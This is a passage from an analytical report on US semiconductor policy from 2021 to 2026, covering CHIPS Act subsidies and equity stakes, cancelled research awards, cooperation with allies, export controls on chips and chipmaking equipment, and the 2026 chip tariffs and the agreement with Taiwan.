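Supporters hoped the stake would help Intel become a national champion in advanced chipmaking, while critics warned of favouritism and political interference. *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that Young, whose work laid the foundation for the law, said Congress had never intended it to let the government take a major stake in Intel or any other large company. The department's seven new deals, announced in July 2026, would provide $874 million in return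 for minority stakes. *US backing grows, but Intel insists turnaround remains independently run* (Yu, 2026) reports that Intel still insisted in October that it was running its turnaround independently.

In 2025, by contrast, Congress raised the investment tax credit, the least selective part of the subsidy, from 25 to 35 percent. To qualify, a company must begin construction before 31 December 2026.

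The research programme fared much worse. The Biden administration had awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit, to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. In August 2025 Commerce cancelled the award, arguing that the government had set up Natcast illegally. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the next month. Plans for a prototyping facility in Arizona and a shared centre in New York for advanced lithography research also lost their funding. Altogether, Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards, and it had spent only about 5 percent of the $11 billion Congress provided.

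Small firms lost the most from this, because the shared facilities would have let them test ideas without buying their own equipment. The Commerce Department now plans to run the centre itself. The law requires it to involve the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, but in May 2026 Commerce officials said they hadn't yet consulted any of them.

Commerce has redirected some of the money to individual companies, usually in return for shares. The recipients include xLight, which is developing a new light source for lithography, and SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials. Nine preliminary awards, worth about $2 billion in total, are for quantum computing. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reported that four more firms won up to $389 million in October 2026 for research on power semiconductors. Some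 of these projects may succeed, but a company with a grant has no obvious reason to open its laboratory to competitors.

### Were the subsidies worth it?

One objection to the funding is that companies would have built the fabs without it. *Architect of CHIPS Act Speaks on Its Impact* (Patterson, 2022) recounts that TSMC agreed in May 2020 to build its first Arizona plant. On 8 June 2021, more than a year before Congress provided any money, the White House credited the Commerce Department with supporting nearly $75 billion of private investment in American chips.

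The usual reply is that companies were already counting on the subsidies. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021. Intel made its Ohio plans depend on the bill and postponed them in June 2022 when Congress stalled. Companies seeking grants have a reason to say they need them, so their statements aren't strong evidence. The early hiring is better evidence, though it can't show how many fabs companies would have built without subsidies.

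Kannan and Feldgoise thought Washington was too focused on fabs and could neglect packaging and the many smaller suppliers in Asia. Commerce has since spread the money more widely, with 11 of the 49 projects producing materials and nine doing packaging or testing. But some of the new materials projects are only distantly related to chipmaking. USA Rare Earth, for example, won $277 million and a loan of up to $1.3 billion for mining, metals and magnets.

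Keeping the fabs competitive is another cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2023 that making chips in the United States might cost 30 to 45 percent more than elsewhere, and a construction grant doesn't remove the higher running costs. Kannan and Feldgoise expected that Congress would have to pay again to keep leading-edge production in the country. The bureau hoped that steady construction would lower costs as workers and suppliers gained experience, and it recommended permanent incentives, such as a permanent investment tax credit.

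## What became of the recommendations on information, allies and export controls

Three of Commerce's recommendations depended much less on Congress: better information about the shortage, cooperation with allies, and protection of the American lead in technology. The Biden administration acted on all of them, but only its work on information clearly grew out of the review.

### Information about the shortage

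The review led directly to the Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force, whose three Cabinet secretaries covered chips, transport, food and construction. When the White House announced the task force in June 2021, it also promised that Commerce would help chip makers, their suppliers and their customers share information.

In September 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies across the supply chain for data on their stocks, orders and production. Responding was voluntary, though Raimondo warned that the government had other ways to get the data if companies refused. Some Asian chip makers were reluctant to reveal details about their customers. The Commerce Department received more than 150 responses and published a summary in January 2022. Demand in 2021 was about 17 percent higher than in 2019, and fabs were already running at over 90 percent of capacity.

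Commerce concluded that the main bottleneck was fab capacity. Better information can stop a carmaker from ordering too few chips, or a nervous buyer from ordering the same chips twice, but it can't increase output when fabs are already full.

The government also set up an early-alert system for pandemic shutdowns at chip plants abroad. In its February 2022 progress report, the White House credited the administration's efforts with fewer shutdown days at American car plants and with new partnerships between carmakers and chip companies. The first claim is hard to check because nobody knows how many days the plants would have lost without those efforts.

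The data request is the best example of the review leading to action. Commerce recommended more information sharing in June, and one of its bureaus asked for the data three months later. But executives had already called for better sharing at the White House meeting in April.

### The $50 billion programme that Congress didn't fund

The 100-day report asked for a second $50 billion, separate from the money for chips, to create a Supply Chain Resilience Program at Commerce. According to King & Spalding, the program would monitor and forecast weak points in supply and invest in a range of critical products.

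Congress came closest to creating the recommended supply chain programme in February 2022, when the House passed its own version of the chip bill with $45 billion for a similar one. The final CHIPS Act left it out. By June 2023, Commerce's trade agency had received $10.8 million for a supply chain team, about 0.02 percent of the recommended sum. Congress doesn't appear to have created the full programme since.

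The White House's *Two Years of Building Stronger Supply Chains and a More Resilient Economy* (2023) acknowledged that Commerce still needed a permanent programme. It nevertheless put tick marks next to this recommendation, which was for a $50 billion programme, to reflect related steps such as a $10.8 million team and a new freight office at the Transportation Department. The same document counted more than 70 of the review's recommendations as complete, but that total isn't very informative if such small steps could earn ticks.

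By December 2024 the small team at Commerce had produced a tool called SCALE, which uses more than 40 indicators to estimate supply risks across all American industries that produce goods. The Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Applauds Release of Inaugural White House Quadrennial Supply Chain Review* reports that nearly 38 percent of those industries relied heavily on products from a single country.

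### The White House council

Sullivan and Deese signed the February 2022 report, which the president's order had required. They promised to make supply chain monitoring permanent, and in November 2023 Biden set up the White House Council on Supply Chain Resilience.

In June 2024, the White House strengthened the council through Executive Order 14123 (White House, 2024). The president's national security and economic advisers co-chair it, just as they jointly coordinated the original review. Its 30 named members include most of the Cabinet. The order requires the council to review critical industries every four years. The council published the first review in December 2024, and the next is due by the end of 2028.

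The council gave the NEC's director a standing role, whereas the 2021 order had mostly assigned reports. But the council had no money of its own, and each department had to pay for its own participation.

Both orders appear to still be in force. President Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on his first day back in office in January 2025, but these two weren't among them. The council may still be inactive. The 2024 order requires it to meet twice a year unless the co-chairs decide a meeting is unnecessary, so it can stop meeting even while the order remains in force.

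The NEC rarely appears in the public record of chip policy in 2026, where the Commerce Department is more visible. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explains the tariffs and export rules, and the U.S. Trade Representative handles trade cases against chip-making countries. The NEC may still settle disputes between departments in private.

### Working with allies

As part of its advice on allies, Commerce recommended using commercial diplomacy to get their companies to invest and build in the United States. The June 2021 announcement cited more than $17 billion that South Korean companies had already promised to spend on American chip projects.

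The chapter also recommended that Congress pay for a Multilateral Semiconductors Security Fund, which the 2021 defence act had authorized. The fund would support joint research with allies, and diplomats would use it to align policies on export controls, foreign investment and subsidies. The CHIPS Act's $500 million for work with allies had to cover telecommunications security as well as chips. The State Department used some of it to study how countries such as Costa Rica and Vietnam could do more chip packaging and testing.

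Most of the other work with allies took the form of meetings and agreements:

- In October 2021 Biden hosted a supply chain summit with the European Union and 14 other countries.
- In 2021 the United States and the European Union started a supply chain working group in their new Trade and Technology Council. They later agreed to warn each other about chip shortages and share information on subsidies.
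- In July 2022 Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken hosted a ministerial meeting on supply chains. By June 2023, 28 countries had joined a statement of shared principles.
- In May 2023 the 14 members of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a group that includes Japan and South Korea, largely finished negotiating a supply chain agreement.

The October summit followed from the review's recommendation for a global forum. The review's link to the other initiatives is weaker. The European Union, for example, had proposed a joint technology council in December 2020, before Biden took office.

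Taiwan was missing from both the October summit and the Indo-Pacific framework. Many governments avoid official dealings with Taiwan because China claims it, so a broad forum is an awkward place to discuss the chips of greatest concern in the review. The United States dealt with Taiwan separately or in smaller groups, including an informal one with Japan and South Korea that officials called Chip 4.

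The Trump administration started its own initiative, Pax Silica, in December 2025. It is a declaration, led by the State Department, on securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel signed it at the start, and Taiwan took part in the launch meeting without signing. Its aims overlap with the 2021 recommendations, but this is weak evidence that the recommendations influenced it, because by 2025 American officials of both parties had been trying to build such groups for years.

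### What the chapter advised on export controls

Commerce recommended controls on "critical semiconductor equipment and technologies", coordinated with the other countries that supply them. The controls were meant to limit advanced chipmaking in "countries of concern" while keeping American companies in the lead. Commerce also recommended that the government keep considering weak points in the chip industry when reviewing foreign takeovers, and encourage allies to set up similar reviews.

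The review's advice on export controls included no specific new controls, as lawyers at Baker McKenzie noted in Global Compliance News' *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports* (2021). They guessed at likely targets based on the American strengths the review described, such as chip design software and machines for etching and depositing layers on wafers.

The emphasis on allies makes sense because the United States doesn't make all the critical tools. The most advanced lithography machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and Japan makes other essential equipment. If Washington blocks the sale of an American machine to China and a Japanese company sells a similar one, the American firm loses the sale and China can still build its fab. Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association had urged the bureau to work with allies, particularly on export controls.

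### How the actual controls compare

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced controls that went well beyond this advice. They restricted exports of equipment for making advanced chips in China and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese fabs make such chips. The chapter's advice was mainly about China's ability to make chips, but the controls also restricted sales to China of the powerful chips used to train AI systems and run supercomputers.

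The United States imposed the controls alone. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* called this "a risky gamble" and argued that Washington needed Europe and Asia to adopt similar rules. Japan and the Netherlands introduced equipment controls in 2023, but that November Thea Kendler, a Commerce official, said the formal international groups that coordinate export controls had still not reached consensus. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* (2023) reported that the department had just tightened its own rules again because it "could not wait" for allies to act.

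The controls kept growing until January 2025, when Biden issued his last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set conditions on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew it, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). Trump's July 2025 AI plan proposed controls on parts for chipmaking machines, as Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* (2025) reported, but Trump also approved sales to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.

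The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of chip sales to China think the sales keep American companies competitive and may keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips. Opponents reply that the sales fill a gap China can't yet fill itself. Some critics of export controls also think the controls push China to develop its own technology faster, although China was already pursuing self-reliance.

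On 16 November 2026 Commerce tightened the rules again with a 132-page rule meant to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick judged the risk of diversion to be higher than normal.

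| | Advice of June 2021 | Rules of October 2022 | Rule of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main targets | Critical chipmaking equipment and technology | Equipment, technical help and advanced computing chips | AI chips for data centres abroad |
| Countries | "Countries of concern" | China | More than 20 countries under arms embargoes, plus five others |
| Allies and partners | Coordinate with countries that supply the technology | No ally joined at first | Four of the five others belong to the Indo-Pacific framework |

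The United States and its allies have not finished coordinating their controls on chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* argues that the existing international system is too slow and inflexible for the kind of controls Washington now uses, so the success of those controls depends on whether allies can act outside it. In April 2026, according to Just Security, a House committee approved the STRIDE Act, which would require the State Department to work with allies on aligning chip controls. The Commerce Department had recommended much the same thing in 2021.

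### Where the controls came from

The review deserves little credit for the 2022 controls. During Trump's first term, the government had already restricted sales to Chinese companies such as the telecommunications group Huawei, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains. In 2020 it extended the Huawei restrictions to chips that foreign fabs made with American technology, and added SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its list of restricted companies. It had also pressed the Dutch government not to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

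In March 2021, three months before the review came out, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended coordinating export controls on chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands. Congress had set up the independent commission in 2018. Its advice was more specific than Commerce's and linked chipmaking equipment directly to competition over AI.

Sullivan is the most obvious link between the review and the controls. He helped run the review, and in September 2022 he said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. But that was a broader view of competition with China, which he could have reached without a study of supply chains. The review shows that Commerce officially supported controls on chip equipment 16 months before the October rules. It doesn't explain why the administration chose those rules or included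 AI chips.

### Tariffs on chips

Commerce did not propose tariffs on chips in 2021. The 100-day report suggested considering a Section 232 investigation only for a type of magnet used in motors. Section 232 lets the president tax imports after Commerce investigates their effect on national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*.

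On 14 January 2026, Trump used this power to impose a 25 percent tariff on a narrow range of advanced logic chips and products containing them. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exemptions: repairs, research, start-ups, public sector use, consumer electronics, civil industrial uses and American data centres.

The data centre exemption removes most of what the tariff might have covered. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that companies imported $143.2 billion of data-processing equipment almost duty-free in the first half of 2026. At the full rate, they would have owed about $36 billion.

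The tariff has so many exemptions for American buyers that its clearer use is for chips bound for China. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The government could collect that share through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

The January proclamation also raised the possibility of much wider tariffs on chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. Commerce was supposed to report on the data centre market by 1 July to help decide whether that exemption survived, but it hadn't published the report by late August. By then the administration was preparing a tariff plan that could cover servers, laptops and games consoles, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*.

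A tariff on chips alone would miss most foreign chips, because they usually enter the country inside finished products. Taxing those products would cover the chips inside them, but it would also raise prices for many more American buyers.

Lutnick argued in September that the policy would be "targeted", and that companies producing in the United States wouldn't pay the tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The policy is meant to attract factories through access to the American market, whereas the CHIPS Act used subsidies. Tariffs raise money for the government rather than costing it money, but buyers of imported chips pay at least part of the tariff.

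The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, estimated that ending the data centre exemption would cost the economy about $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. Its members would pay much of the tariff, so they have a strong reason to emphasise the costs. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts who doubted that tariffs alone could reshape such a global industry. China also has an interest in the outcome, but fabs do take years to build, and companies may hesitate to build them in response to a tariff that the next president could remove.

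### The agreement with Taiwan

The day after the tariff proclamation, Commerce announced a trade and investment agreement with Taiwan. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore US Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* describes it as trading investment for tariff relief. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees.

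In return, Taiwanese chip companies would get tariff-free quotas based on how much capacity they build in the United States. While building a plant, a company could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the limit would fall to 1.5 times the new capacity. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import chips from up to 50,000 wafers a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

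These quotas are worth little while the tariff is so narrow. They would matter much more if Trump imposed the wider tariffs, so Taiwanese companies have a reason to build before he decides. Some critics in Taiwan worry that moving production abroad will weaken the "silicon shield", the idea that other countries will protect Taiwan because they need its chips. If they are right, reducing the dependence that Commerce warned about in 2021 would have an uncomfortable side effect for the United States.

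### The position in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Trump visited TSMC's site in Arizona, where the company announced another $100 billion of investment. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) puts the potential total at $365 billion. Other reports give $265 billion, as does the Commerce Department's website, so it's unclear whether that figure already includes the new money. The threat of tariffs may have encouraged TSMC to invest, but demand for AI chips probably did too.

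Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that after the ceremony Trump warned that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry. The Trade Representative had also proposed extra duties of up to 25 percent on South Korean goods, partly because two Korean companies have more than 70 percent of the world market for DRAM. According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026), those duties wouldn't apply to chips, because Section 232 already covers them.

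These policies can work against each other, as they did for South Korea's SK hynix. Its subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory plants in New York State, partly with money from an expanded factory in Dalian, China. SK hynix needed American licences to send more chipmaking equipment to Dalian, but the US government didn't grant them, and Solidigm dropped the New York plants. SK hynix is still building a $4 billion packaging and research facility in Indiana, but that facility won't make up for the lost flash memory production.
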